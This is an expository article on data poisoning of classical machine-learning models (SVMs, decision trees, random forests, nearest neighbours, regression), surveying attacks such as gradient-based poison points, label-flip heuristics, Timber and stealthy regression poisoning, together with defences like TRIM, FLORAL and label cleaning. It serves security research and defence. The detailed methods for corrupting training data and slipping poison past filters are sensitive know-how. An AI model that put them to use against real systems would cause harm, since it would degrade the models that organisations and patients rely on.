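# Data poisoning and certified defences for decision trees, support vector machines, nearest neighbours and other non-neural learners

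## The learners, the attacker and the ways to corrupt a training set

Data poisoning is the corruption of a training set to make the model trained on it make mistakes. The attacker may be a spammer whose emails end up among the messages a spam filter learns from, or a paid annotator who deliberately mislabels images. Researchers design both attacks and certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack of a stated size can change a stated outcome. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers from 15 years of this work and concentrates on computer vision, where neural networks dominate. Older learners, such as support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours, have simpler training rules, so one can often trace exactly how a changed example changes the model, which makes proofs possible.

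A *learner* is a training procedure, and a *model* is what it produces. Each training example has features x (a list of numbers) and a label y.

### The learners

A linear classifier gives an input the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is an offset, and predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign of the score. Many such classifiers may separate the same two classes. The support vector machine (SVM) looks for the one with the widest margin, the strip between the surfaces f(x) = 1 and f(x) = −1, whose width is 2/‖w‖. Real data seldom separate cleanly, so the SVM tolerates violations at a price, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). An example with label +1 costs nothing at a score of 2, costs 0.6 at a score of 0.4 and costs 2.5 at a score of −1.5. Training minimises

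½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where the constant C sets the price of violations against the width of the margin. Logistic regression and ridge regression keep the linear score and replace the hinge loss with the logistic loss and the squared loss.

The same problem has a second form, the dual, in which every training example has a weight αᵢ between 0 and C. Training maximises

Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0,

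and the score of a new input is f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b. The function K, the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. For the plain linear SVM it is the dot product; the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²) gives a curved boundary instead. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, sort the training examples by these weights. Reserve points have weight 0 and lie safely outside the margin, margin support vectors have a weight strictly between 0 and C, and error support vectors have the full weight C and violate the margin.

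An example's weight in a trained SVM does not limit the harm it can do once an attacker changes its label. For example, an SVM trained with C = 1 on three single-feature examples (−1 with label −1, and 1 and 5 with label +1) learns f(x) = x. The two inner points get weight ½ each and the point at 5 gets weight 0. Deleting the point at 5 changes nothing, but flipping its label to −1 moves the minimum to w = 0 and b = −1, so the model predicts −1 for every input. C caps the weight, but the weight multiplies the example's features, so under a linear kernel one inserted point with very large features can change w greatly. Biggio and colleagues therefore had to restrict how far their attack points could be from the rest of the data.

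A decision tree applies a series of tests to single features, such as whether feature 3 is at most 0.7. The learner builds the tree greedily from the top, never revising an earlier test. At each node it tries every available test, measures how mixed the labels are in the two resulting groups, and keeps the test with the lowest average mixing, weighted by group size. If pₖ is the share of class k in a group, the measure is either the entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, or the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pₖ². Splitting stops at a set depth, or when a group has only one label or is too small. Each leaf predicts the majority label of the training examples that reach it.

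Suppose the training set holds ten emails, five spam and five legitimate. The question "does it contain a link?" separates four spam emails from the other six, with a weighted Gini impurity of 0.17. The question "is it longer than 100 words?" puts four spam emails and one legitimate email in one group, and one spam and four legitimate in the other, with an impurity of 0.32. The tree uses the link question at its root because its impurity is lower. An attacker then relabels one spam email as legitimate, choosing one that contains a link but that the length question had put in the mostly legitimate group. The impurity of the link question rises to 0.32 and that of the length question falls to 0.16, so the length question becomes the root, and the questions below it may change too.

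A random forest trains many trees and takes their majority vote. It trains each tree on a random resample of the training set and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. Boosting trains trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers do almost no training. They store the training set and give a new input the majority label among the k stored points closest to it. The Python library scikit-learn also offers a version that uses every point within a fixed radius r, with a separate outlier label for inputs that have no stored points within the radius. The two versions react differently to poisoning. If k = 5 and the vote is three to two, a new point with the minority label, placed right next to the input, displaces the farthest of the five. If the displaced point had the majority label,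 the vote becomes two to three and the prediction changes. With a fixed radius, no point is displaced, so the same insertion only ties the vote at three to three.

Naive Bayes counts how often each feature value occurs in each class, treats the features as independent, and predicts the class under which the input is most probable. Because training consists only of counting, an attacker can calculate the effect of an extra example by hand.

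### The attacker

An attacker can change a training set in four ways. A label flip changes an example's label but not its features. An insertion adds an example, and a deletion removes one. A modification replaces an example with an arbitrary one, which is equivalent to one deletion and one insertion. The poisoning budget is the largest number of changes the attacker can make, and the perturbation set contains every training set the attacker can produce within that budget. With 1,000 examples, two classes and a budget of three label flips, the perturbation set contains 166,667,501 training sets. If the attacker can insert examples with real-valued features, the set is infinite, so nobody can check a learner's robustness by retraining on every member.

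The changes an attacker can make depend on how the data are collected. Biggio and colleagues point out that attackers can seldom access an existing database but can often supply new data. Insertion is therefore the natural choice for an outsider. Flipping labels requires some role in the labelling. Designers of attacks give deletion little attention, although a contributor can carry it out by withholding or withdrawing records.

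Attackers also differ in what they want. An availability attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test distribution. A targeted attack aims to change the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs while leaving the rest of the model intact to avoid detection. A backdoor attack teaches the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase in an email. According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), the model must be flexible enough to learn both the real task and the backdoor, a condition that matters for simple learners. Papers use these terms differently. In *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), an availability attack is one that makes a filter block harmless inputs, even if it blocks only a single chosen message.

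Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the learner, its settings and the training set. A black-box attacker lacks some or all of this knowledge, and may collect similar data, train a substitute model, craft poison against it and hope that the poison also works on the real target. Biggio and colleagues call full knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but defend the assumption because it yields a worst-case analysis. Barreno and colleagues also prefer to err by overestimating the attacker.

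Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model. Spammers evade a filter when they swap in synonyms or put spaces inside telltale words, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes tests of both tricks against a Bayesian model. A proof of robustness to poisoning gives no protection against evasion, because it holds the test input fixed and varies the training set.

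Poisoning also differs from random label noise, which occurs without regard to its effect. In experiments on handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues added a single mislabelled image to a training set of 100. The SVM's error rate was 2–5% when the image's label was randomly flipped, and 15–20% after they altered its pixels to do as much damage as possible. A learner that tolerates random labelling errors may therefore still fail against a deliberate attack.

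### An early case: spam filters

Spam detectors were among the first security tools built on machine learning and therefore, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), the first to come under attack. By 2004 researchers were padding spam with harmless words. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) reports that random words worked against the SpamBayes filter but not against CRM114. Much of that early work mixed evasion with poisoning, since the padding disguised the message and also corrupted the filter's word counts if the filter later trained on it.

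Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied poisoning on its own in 2008, using the spam filter SpamBayes. SpamBayes, a relative of naive Bayes, gives each word a spam score based on how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a message. Nelson's team assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, say every week, on all the mail it receives. The attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and the filter always trains on the attack emails as spam. That label is correct, so the attack only inserts emails and flips no labels.

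In the dictionary attack, each inserted email contains a huge list of ordinary words. Suppose a word occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails. Its raw spam score, the rate in spam divided by the sum of the rates in spam and legitimate mail, is 0. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word to the spam raises its rate there to 101/5,101, or about 2%, against 1% in legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.66. The same happens to every other word on the list. In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, adding 101 attack emails to a training set of 10,000 was enough to make the filter useless to most users. That is only about 1% of the messages, but a budget counted in examples can greatly understate the size of an attack. Nelson and colleagues note that at 2% of the messages, the attack emails held six to seven times as many words as the entire original training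 set.

Their focused attack targets a particular email. A dishonest contractor, for instance, could send spam containing the names of a competitor and its products, so that the filter later hides the competitor's bid. With 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing only 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The team also tried a defence that measures how each incoming email affects accuracy on a small validation set and rejects the harmful ones. It caught every dictionary-attack email without discarding any ordinary spam, but it failed against the focused attack because that attack affects a message that has not yet arrived.

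The conditions that made this possible still exist outside email. Classical learners are still commonly used on tables with a modest number of columns, in fields such as fraud scoring, intrusion detection and malware detection, and outsiders supply part of the data in all three. Biggio and colleagues mention web repositories and honeypots (decoy systems that invite attack), which collect malware samples for training and accept whatever an attacker sends.

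### How realistic are these attackers?

Companies worry about poisoning more than they encounter it. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) cite earlier interviews in which 28 organisations ranked it as their largest concern. Their own survey of 139 practitioners found two incidents. One reply was vague, and the other described an attack from inside the supply chain, in which employees of a partner firm who felt threatened by automation "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". Another respondent saw a malware detector deteriorate after one family of malware swamped its training data, and blamed a badly configured filter. Among those who considered poisoning irrelevant, the most common reason (14 replies) was that outsiders could not reach the training data. Eight doubted that anyone had a motive.

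In a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Of these, 71.6% reported that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% that the data were public. The researchers also examined 16 poisoning papers, mostly on images, from an earlier review. Thirteen let the attacker alter 10–30% of the training set, and the other three allowed more. The researchers used the share of training data that came from public sources as a proxy for what an outsider could alter. At most 10.7% of participants fell in the 10–30% band, while 20.4% had some public data but less than 10%, and 30.3% had none. They conclude that research has assumed attackers can alter too much of the training data.

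The comparison of bands overstates the gap, though the point about access in general seems right. A firm that takes half its data from public sources is open to an attack that needs 20%, even though it falls outside the 10–30% band. The relevant figure is the number of firms that expose at least the share an attack requires. Grosse and colleagues use this reasoning when they estimate that an attack needing 5% of the data could reach about 40% of their sample. The comparison also errs in the other direction by treating public data as if the attacker controlled it. The attacker still has to place poison where the firm will collect it and get it past quality checks, which the survey did not cover.

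Cinà and colleagues make a related complaint that some attacks require control of the entire training set, which few real attackers have, and that crude attacks that flip many labels invite suspicion. They want research on attackers who control only a few examples. They also criticise the defences, because few have been tested against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

A certificate whose proof covers the whole perturbation set holds however the attacker finds the worst member, so overestimating the attacker's knowledge can make the result pessimistic but not false. Its usefulness then depends on whether the budget it covers is large enough for the threat. A certified radius (the largest budget the proof covers) of 0.5% of the training set is of little use to a firm that gets a third of its data from strangers, but may be ample for one where a single disgruntled annotator labels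 a few dozen examples out of many thousands.

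## Attacks on support vector machines and linear models

Finding the most harmful training set within a poisoning budget means solving one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker chooses poison examples P to make some loss A as large as possible. But A depends on the trained model, and training is itself a minimisation, because the learner picks the parameters θ with the lowest training loss L on the clean data D and the poison together:

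maximise A(θ*(P)) over P, where θ*(P) minimises L(D ∪ P, θ) over θ.

A is the average loss on clean validation data in an availability attack, and the loss on the chosen inputs in a targeted attack. The poison affects A only through training, so in principle the attacker must retrain the model for every candidate P.

Least squares with a single feature can be solved by hand. The learner predicts y as w·x and sets w = Σxy / Σx². Suppose the clean examples give Σxy = 1.5 and Σx² = 3, so that w = 0.5, and the attacker may insert one example with y = 0 and x anywhere between 0 and 1. Training then gives w = 1.5 / (3 + x²), which falls as x grows, so the attacker picks x = 1 and lowers w to 0.375. The derivative of w with respect to x, −3x / (3 + x²)², is negative for positive x, so the attacker can tell that increasing x lowers w without retraining. Attacks on larger models also use the derivative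 of the trained parameters with respect to the inserted example, but there is usually no formula for those parameters to differentiate.

An attack shows only that a certain amount of damage is possible, so establishing an upper limit requires a certificate. If the best poison an attack finds raises the error to 20%, the true maximum is at least 20%, and a better search may find a more damaging poison.

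### A gradient for the support vector machine

Biggio and colleagues obtained the derivative for an SVM from the conditions that every trained SVM satisfies. Their attacker inserts one example, fixes its label y_c, and moves its features x_c to increase the total hinge loss on a validation set. After training, every margin support vector i lies on the edge of the margin, so yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1, and the weights satisfy the dual constraint Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ = 0.

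Now move x_c by a tiny amount and retrain. If the step is small enough, no example changes group, so the reserve points keep weight 0 and the error support vectors keep weight C. Only the weights of the margin support vectors and the offset b can adjust, and they must adjust so that the margin support vectors stay on the edge. Take the case where the attack point itself violates the margin, so its weight α_c stays at C. Write Qᵢⱼ for yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) and d for a small change. Then

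Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ dαⱼ + yᵢ db + α_c dQᵢ_c = 0 for every margin support vector i, and Σⱼ yⱼ dαⱼ = 0,

where j runs over the margin support vectors. With m of them, these are m + 1 linear equations in m + 1 unknowns: the m weight changes and db. The term dQᵢ_c is known, because it depends only on how the kernel responds to a move of x_c. For the linear kernel, K(xᵢ, x_c) changes by xᵢ·dx_c. Solving the equations shows how the trained SVM would respond, and the change in validation loss follows:

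dA = −Σₖ [Σⱼ Qₖⱼ dαⱼ + yₖ db + α_c dQₖ_c],

where k runs over the validation examples whose loss is above zero. Repeating this for each feature of x_c gives the gradient. The attack takes a small step along it, retrains the SVM, works out the groups again, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

The method uses the kernel only through its derivative, so it also works with curved boundaries and produces an actual input. Earlier attacks on non-linear kernels produced a point in the kernel's implicit feature space, which an attacker can't practically turn into an input. The search finds only a local maximum, which depends on the starting point. Because α_c multiplies every term in the gradient, an attack point that moves into the reserve group, where α_c is zero, has a zero gradient and stops moving.

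The digit experiment covered three pairs (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0) with a linear kernel, C = 1 and 500 validation images. Each run began with an image of one digit labelled as the other, and the attack then used the gradient to change its pixels. The bottom of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened until it resembled a 1, and the lower part of a 9 labelled as an 8 grew rounder. The jump in error from 2–5% to 15–20% comes from example runs. When Biggio and colleagues inserted more points and averaged over many random training sets, the error rose steadily with the share of poison. It also varied widely between runs, which they attributed to the small samples.

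The attacker in this experiment also controls the label of the inserted image. Biggio and colleagues call this an important practical limitation, because a spammer can send any message but cannot make the recipients label it as the attack requires.

### Skipping the inner problem

Beta poisoning, an attack by Cinà and others, avoids slow retraining at every step by dropping the inner problem. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) describe how it works in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*. The attacker draws some examples from a target class and mixes them in proportions β into a new example. The attacker then uses gradient ascent to adjust β until the new example lies where the target class is densest, according to a smoothed estimate of its distribution, and adds it to the training data with the other class's label. Enough such points make the classes impossible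 to separate with a straight boundary, which hurts linear models in particular.

The shortcut makes the poison examples easier to detect because it pushes them all towards the same dense region, near the mean of the class opposite their label. Gulciftci and Gursoy built four filters on this observation. One flags any example whose average distance to its nearest neighbours (by default, the nearest tenth of the dataset) falls below a threshold. Another flags an example if the majority label among its nearest neighbours changes when the neighbourhood doubles in size. The third looks for a cluster near the opposite class's mean, and the fourth looks for examples within a set distance of that mean. On the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, the nearest-neighbour distance filter and the distance-to-mean filter caught every poison example and flagged no legitimate ones.

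Those scores measure how well the filters detect the output of one algorithm. The poisoned points cluster because the attack maximises only density. An attacker who knew about the filters could add a penalty for points that lie too close together, although each point would then do somewhat less harm. The experiments do not establish an upper bound on the damage this variant could cause.

### Choosing which labels to flip

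An attacker who can only flip labels cannot change the features, so there are no continuous variables to optimise by gradient ascent. The inner problem is still to train the SVM, but the outer problem is now to choose which labels to flip. With 200 training examples and a budget of 20 flips, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to use the whole budget, and the attacker has to train an SVM to evaluate each one. Flips also interact, so the 20 labels that do the most damage individually may not be the most damaging set. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues class the problem as NP-hard and compare four heuristics for it in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022, first released in 2015).

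Their method alfa looks for labels that the original model fits badly but a retrained model fits well. It includes every example twice, once with each label, and weights the flipped copy by q, between 0 and 1, and the true copy by 1 − q. It alternates between training an SVM on the weighted copies and adjusting the weights, then flips the labels with the largest q. A variant, alfa-cr, lets labels take any value in a range and uses gradient ascent, with a gradient derived from the same margin conditions as in the 2012 attack. It progressively flips the labels that have moved furthest. Another, alfa-tilt, chooses flips to rotate the boundary as far as possible. It repeatedly draws a random boundary, uses it to pick flips that all push in a consistent direction, retrains, and keeps the set that turns the real boundary most. The slowest method, correlated clusters, starts from random single flips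 and grows them into sets. At each stage it tries random additions, retrains, and keeps those that raise the error most.

Xiao and colleagues compared these four heuristics with three simple strategies: flipping the labels nearest the boundary, flipping those farthest from it, and flipping at random (taking the best of ten random draws). On an artificial dataset with a curved class boundary, the correlated-clusters attack flipped 20 of 200 labels and raised the test error of an SVM with a Gaussian kernel from 2.5% to 21.75%. They also tested the attacks on five public datasets, using 500 training examples from each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four heuristics pushed the error close to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the simple strategies barely reached 30%. Flipping the farthest labels did work fairly well against linear SVMs, but not against those with a Gaussian kernel.

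The Gaussian kernel did not protect the SVM against label flips. Its value never exceeds 1, and researchers had recommended bounded kernels on theoretical grounds because they limit the effect of a single example with extreme features. A label flip needs no extreme features, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that a curved boundary may be easier to bend. Their attacker knows the whole training set and can flip any label equally easily, so the results describe a worst case for the SVM rather than a typical incident.

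Biggio, Nelson and Laskov found in 2011 that well-chosen label flips could poison even SVMs trained to be robust to label errors, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). The same survey describes a 2017 attack by Zhao and others that chose flips by gradient ascent and worked on linear models whose details the attacker did not know.

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, propose FLORAL, a defence that exposes the SVM to label flips during training. In each round, a simulated attacker ranks the training examples by their dual weights α, takes the top B, and flips the labels of k of them at random. The SVM then takes one gradient step on the dual problem with the flipped labels, and a projection brings the weights back within their limits. Bal and colleagues report that, after training on labels poisoned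 by attacks including alfa and alfa-tilt, FLORAL kept more of its test accuracy than rival methods as the attacker's budget grew.

They also prove a theorem about the stability of the training procedure. If the weights start close enough to an equilibrium of the game and the steps are small, the weights stay close and converge to it. The theorem does not bound how much a flipped label can change a prediction, so it is not a certificate.

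There is also reason to doubt that the simulated attacker is the strongest possible, as Bal and colleagues intend it to be. It chooses examples with large weights because these determine the current boundary. The alfa-tilt method tends to choose reserve points instead, because a confidently classified example becomes a serious violation once its label changes. In the earlier example of an SVM trained on three points, flipping either of the inner points, which have weight ½, makes the model misclassify one of the original examples. Flipping the point at 5, which has weight 0, makes it misclassify two. An attacker who considers only the two largest weights would miss that flip at the start of training. FLORAL's results against alfa-tilt suggest that its training helps against some attacks it did not simulate, but do not show that it helps against all of them.

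### Aiming at a chosen model

The attacks above raise the loss without aiming for a particular model. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2021), Suya and others describe an attacker who first picks a target model, for example one that fails on a particular group of inputs, and then looks for examples to insert so that training produces it. At each step the attacker trains on the clean data plus the poison so far, and adds the example on which the current model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most. Suya and others prove that, for convex losses such as the hinge loss, the trained model approaches the target as the poison accumulates, provided the target is attainable.

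Comparing losses also shows how many insertions a target requires at the very least. Let J(θ) be the SVM's training objective on the clean data alone, θ₀ the clean model and θₜ the target. If training on the poisoned data yields θₜ, its total objective there can be no higher than that of θ₀. Rearranging gives

number of insertions ≥ (J(θₜ) − J(θ₀)) / (C·G),

where G is the most by which the hinge loss of θ₀ can exceed that of θₜ on an example the attacker is allowed to insert.

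Suppose there are 1,000 clean examples, C = 1 and J(θ₀) = 20, and the clean model gives every permitted example a score between −3 and 3. Its hinge loss on an inserted example is at most 4, so G is at most 4. A model that misclassifies 200 of the clean examples has an objective of at least 200, since each mistake adds at least 1. The attacker therefore needs at least 180/4 = 45 insertions to produce such a model. If permitted examples could score up to 30, the minimum would fall to 6. With the original score range, but with classes that overlapped so much that J(θ₀) was 150, it would be 13. The calculation covers only mistakes on the clean training examples, so a claim about test error would need a further step.

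These two quantities help explain why the same attack can ruin a linear learner on one dataset and barely affect it on another. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya and others work out what the best possible availability attack does when classes follow Gaussian distributions. They prove that linear learners resist it without any defence if the classes are far apart and vary little, and the attacker can place poison only in a small region. Real data are not exactly Gaussian, so the result explains the pattern seen on actual datasets but does not prove a limit on the damage there. It also depends on the learner rejecting inputs outside the permitted region.

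### Regression

In regression the label is a number, so the attacker can choose how wrong to make it. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, adapted a gradient attack on classifiers to linear regression, with every feature and target scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In new versions of the attack, they started each poison example's target at 0 or 1, whichever was farther from its true value, used the gradient to adjust the target as well as the features, and tried measuring the damage on validation data instead of training data. The best combination varied with the dataset. On house prices, with one example in five poisoned, the adapted attack raised the mean squared error of LASSO (linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights) to 0.054, while the best of the new versions raised it to 0.369. Across all the experiments, the error reached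 as much as 155.7 times that of the clean model.

One dataset held patient records for predicting doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. With 20% poison, the median change in LASSO's predicted dose was 139%, and for a tenth of patients it was 359% or more. Even with 8% poison, the predicted dose changed by about 75% for half the patients.

Jagielski and colleagues also developed a much faster attack that needs only the mean and covariance of the training data and the ability to query the model. It draws random points from a normal distribution with those statistics, rounds each feature to 0 or 1, and gives each point whichever extreme target value is further from the model's prediction. On the house data it took about a tenth of a second, compared with more than five minutes for the gradient attack, and was usually somewhat less effective.

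Their defence, TRIM, assumes that the learner knows n, the number of clean training examples. TRIM fits a model to n examples chosen at random, finds the n examples in the full training set with the smallest errors under that model, refits the model to those, and repeats until the loss stops changing. It thus searches for the n examples and the model that together give the lowest loss.

Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound for the best solution to that problem. The n clean examples are one of the available choices, so the lowest loss is at most L*, the loss of a model trained on clean data. At most p of the n chosen examples are poison, so at least n − p are clean, and the squared errors on these clean examples sum to at most n·L*. Their mean squared error is therefore at most L* / (1 − p/n). With one poison example for every four clean ones, that is 1.33 times L*.

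The bound holds for any poisoned data, which makes it stronger than an experimental result, but it has two limitations. It covers only n − p of the clean examples, or 75% in this case, and the rest may have errors of any size. It also applies only to the best solution, which TRIM may not find, because alternating between fitting and selecting can stop at a local minimum. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge this and test the algorithm itself experimentally.

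In those experiments, TRIM's error against the strongest gradient attacks stayed within 1% of the clean model's or fell below it. Older methods did far worse. For ridge regression on the house data, Huber regression, which gives large errors less influence, raised the error to 3.28 times that of the poisoned model with no defence. The test that Nelson's team had used on spam, which rejects examples that harm validation accuracy, also raised the error there, because no single poison example had much effect.

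Eight years later an attack that was not designed against TRIM in particular got past it. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, point out that earlier attacks push poison to extreme values, where defences can spot it. Their attacker maximises

s·(validation error) − (1 − s)·(risk of detection),

where s runs from 0 to 1 and a lower value means more stealth. The risk term compares the poison with two copies of the clean regression line, one shifted up and the other down by σ, the standard deviation of the clean errors. For a single poison example at vertical distance r from the clean line, the risk is proportional to (r² − σ²)². It is zero at a distance of one standard deviation, where plenty of honest examples also lie, and rises steeply further out. The attack divides both terms by reference values so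 that neither swamps the other.

Each such poisoning point has less effect, and the damage to an undefended model shrinks as s falls. The attacker compensates by poisoning more points, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider realistic when the training data come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw. They tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER (a filter that looks for unusual gradients) on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use. At s = 0.1, most of the defences left the model with a higher error than no defence. In one of their illustrations, the poison lies close to the clean data, so TRIM keeps all of it and discards genuine examples instead. The fitted line ends up further from the true one than if TRIM had discarded nothing.

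TRIM's earlier results were accurate for the attacks tested, which were all designed to do the most damage to an undefended model. The resulting poison had large errors, and TRIM removes points with large errors. A defence can pass every test of that kind and still fail against poison that balances damage and error size differently.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear model, which gives a variance for each prediction, and rejects examples based on where they fall relative to that variance. Unlike TRIM, it needs no estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. They report that it improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and much of the data is poisoned. A harder test for any such filter is an attack that replaces the fixed band of one standard deviation with the filter's own rejection rule.

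## Attacks on decision trees, forests, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes

The gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues works because an SVM's boundary shifts slightly when one training example moves slightly. Moving an example slightly in a decision tree's training data usually changes none of the tree's predictions on the validation data. If the example moves far enough that a different test becomes the best one at a node, everything below that node may change at once. The derivative of the validation error is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker cannot use it to decide which way to move the example.

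The attacker can still try changes and retrain. As with the SVM, there are too many possible sets of flips to test them all, so greedy search is the usual compromise. It flips one label, trains a tree, records the accuracy, restores the label and moves on to the next example. After trying every example, it keeps the most harmful flip and starts another round. With 5,000 examples and 500 flips, it may train 2.5 million trees, or 37.5 million if the target is a forest of 15 trees. Stopping each round at the first flip that lowers accuracy saves time. If each round then tests a tenth of the examples on average, the total for a single-tree target falls to 250,000.

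### Timber

Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, keep the greedy search but reduce the computation needed for retraining. They know of no earlier attack designed specifically for decision trees. Their attacker knows the training data, the learner and its settings, and can only flip labels. One flip among thousands of examples rarely changes the best test at the root, but is more likely to change a test deep in the tree, where each node holds few examples. Most of the tree therefore stays the same after a flip, and Timber computes in advance which part will change.

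Timber marks an example as stable at a node if flipping its label would not change the node's best test. It can do this without trying each example separately, because a test's information gain (how much it reduces entropy) depends only on the number of positive and negative examples on each side. A single flip can therefore affect a test in only four ways.

In a node with 11 examples, the best test might put four positives and one negative on the left, and two positives and four negatives on the right, for a gain of 0.16. Flipping a positive on the left lowers the gain to 0.05, and flipping a negative on the right lowers it to 0.07. The other two possible flips make the groups purer. Flipping the negative on the left raises the gain to 0.44, and flipping a positive on the right raises it to 0.31. If flipping one of the left-hand positives would give a rival test a gain of 0.10, the rival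 would replace the current test, so that example is not stable at this node. Timber makes this comparison with every rival test. Tree training already calculates the gain of every test, so the marking adds only a few updates to each calculation.

To evaluate a flip, Timber follows the example down from the root. If the example is stable at a node, the node keeps its test and Timber moves to the child that holds the example. At the first node where the example is not stable, Timber retrains only the sub-tree that starts there. For instance, if the root of a tree with 1,000 examples keeps its test and the affected child holds 400, Timber retrains on at most those 400. This gives the same tree as full retraining, so Timber chooses the same flips as plain greedy search and does the same damage.

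The early-stopping variant also uses the marks to order its search. It scores each example by the share of the training set that Timber would have to retrain on after flipping it, and tries the examples with the lowest scores first.

For a random forest, Timber marks and retrains each tree separately, averages an example's scores over the trees, and measures the loss of accuracy for the whole forest. This works because the trees are independent. In boosting, a flipped label that changes an early tree also changes the errors that every later tree learns to correct, so retraining one sub-tree is not enough. Calzavara and colleagues leave boosted trees to future work, along with attacks that change features and attacks on chosen inputs.

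### How much damage Timber does

Calzavara and colleagues attacked random forests of 7 to 15 trees on four tabular datasets, Musk2 (molecules classed as musks or non-musks), Wine, Spambase (emails) and Breast-Cancer. They flipped the labels of 1–10% of the training examples, all from the positive class. At 10%, plain greedy search did not finish on Musk2 within ten hours, while Timber took 1 hour 41 minutes and its early-stopping variant 29 minutes. On Spambase, greedy search took 6 hours 55 minutes, Timber 3 hours 7 minutes and the early-stopping variant 15 minutes. The saving was small on Wine, where most flips affected large sub-trees. On Breast-Cancer, which has only 569 examples, Timber was slightly slower than greedy search.

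They measured the damage mainly by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actual positives the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The table gives the scores at a 10% budget, with and without two defences.

| Dataset | Clean | Timber | Timber, label cleaning | Timber, bagging | Early stopping | Early stopping, label cleaning | Early stopping, bagging |
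|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

On Musk2, the early-stopping variant did more damage than the full search. This can happen because flips interact, so picking the most harmful flip in each round may not produce the most harmful set. For single trees, there are proofs that bound the damage to predictions.

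On Musk2, accuracy fell less than the F1 score, from 0.96 to 0.88, because about 85% of the examples are non-musks and the forest still classified most of those correctly. With a budget of 10% of the training set, or about 528 examples, the attacker relabelled nearly two thirds of the roughly 814 musks. This may be why Entropy, a cruder attack that does not use the tree learner, also lowered the F1 score to 0.49. On Spambase, a 10% budget covers about a quarter of the spam.

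Paudice and others proposed label cleaning by nearest neighbours in 2018. The method finds the training examples closest to each example. If the share of these neighbours with one particular label exceeds a threshold, it gives the example that label, and it can repeat the process several times. It relies on most of the neighbours being correctly labelled. On Musk2, the attacker had flipped most of the musk labels, so a correctly labelled musk could easily be relabelled to match its mislabelled neighbours, and the F1 score recovered only from 0.39 to 0.55.

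The bagging defence draws many small subsets of the training set, trains a forest on each, and takes a majority vote. This also makes it possible to prove how many poisoned examples the vote can withstand. Each defence recovered 0.15 of F1 on average, but still scored 0.16–0.17 below the clean model. The defended models came close to the clean one only on Breast-Cancer, where a tree with a single split already scores 0.95.

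Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings of both defences by their F1 score on validation data, which favours the defender, but the attacks' label flips were chosen against an undefended forest. An attacker who expected label cleaning could flip the labels of whole groups of neighbouring examples, so that the false labels supported one another.

### Random changes to a forest's training data

An attacker who knows nothing about the learner can flip labels at random. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, tested this on Musk2, Spambase, a set of Android apps containing malware, and a set of eye scans from diabetics, after balancing the classes in each. The accuracy of a plain random forest fell by 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped, and by 17 to 23 points when 35% were flipped.

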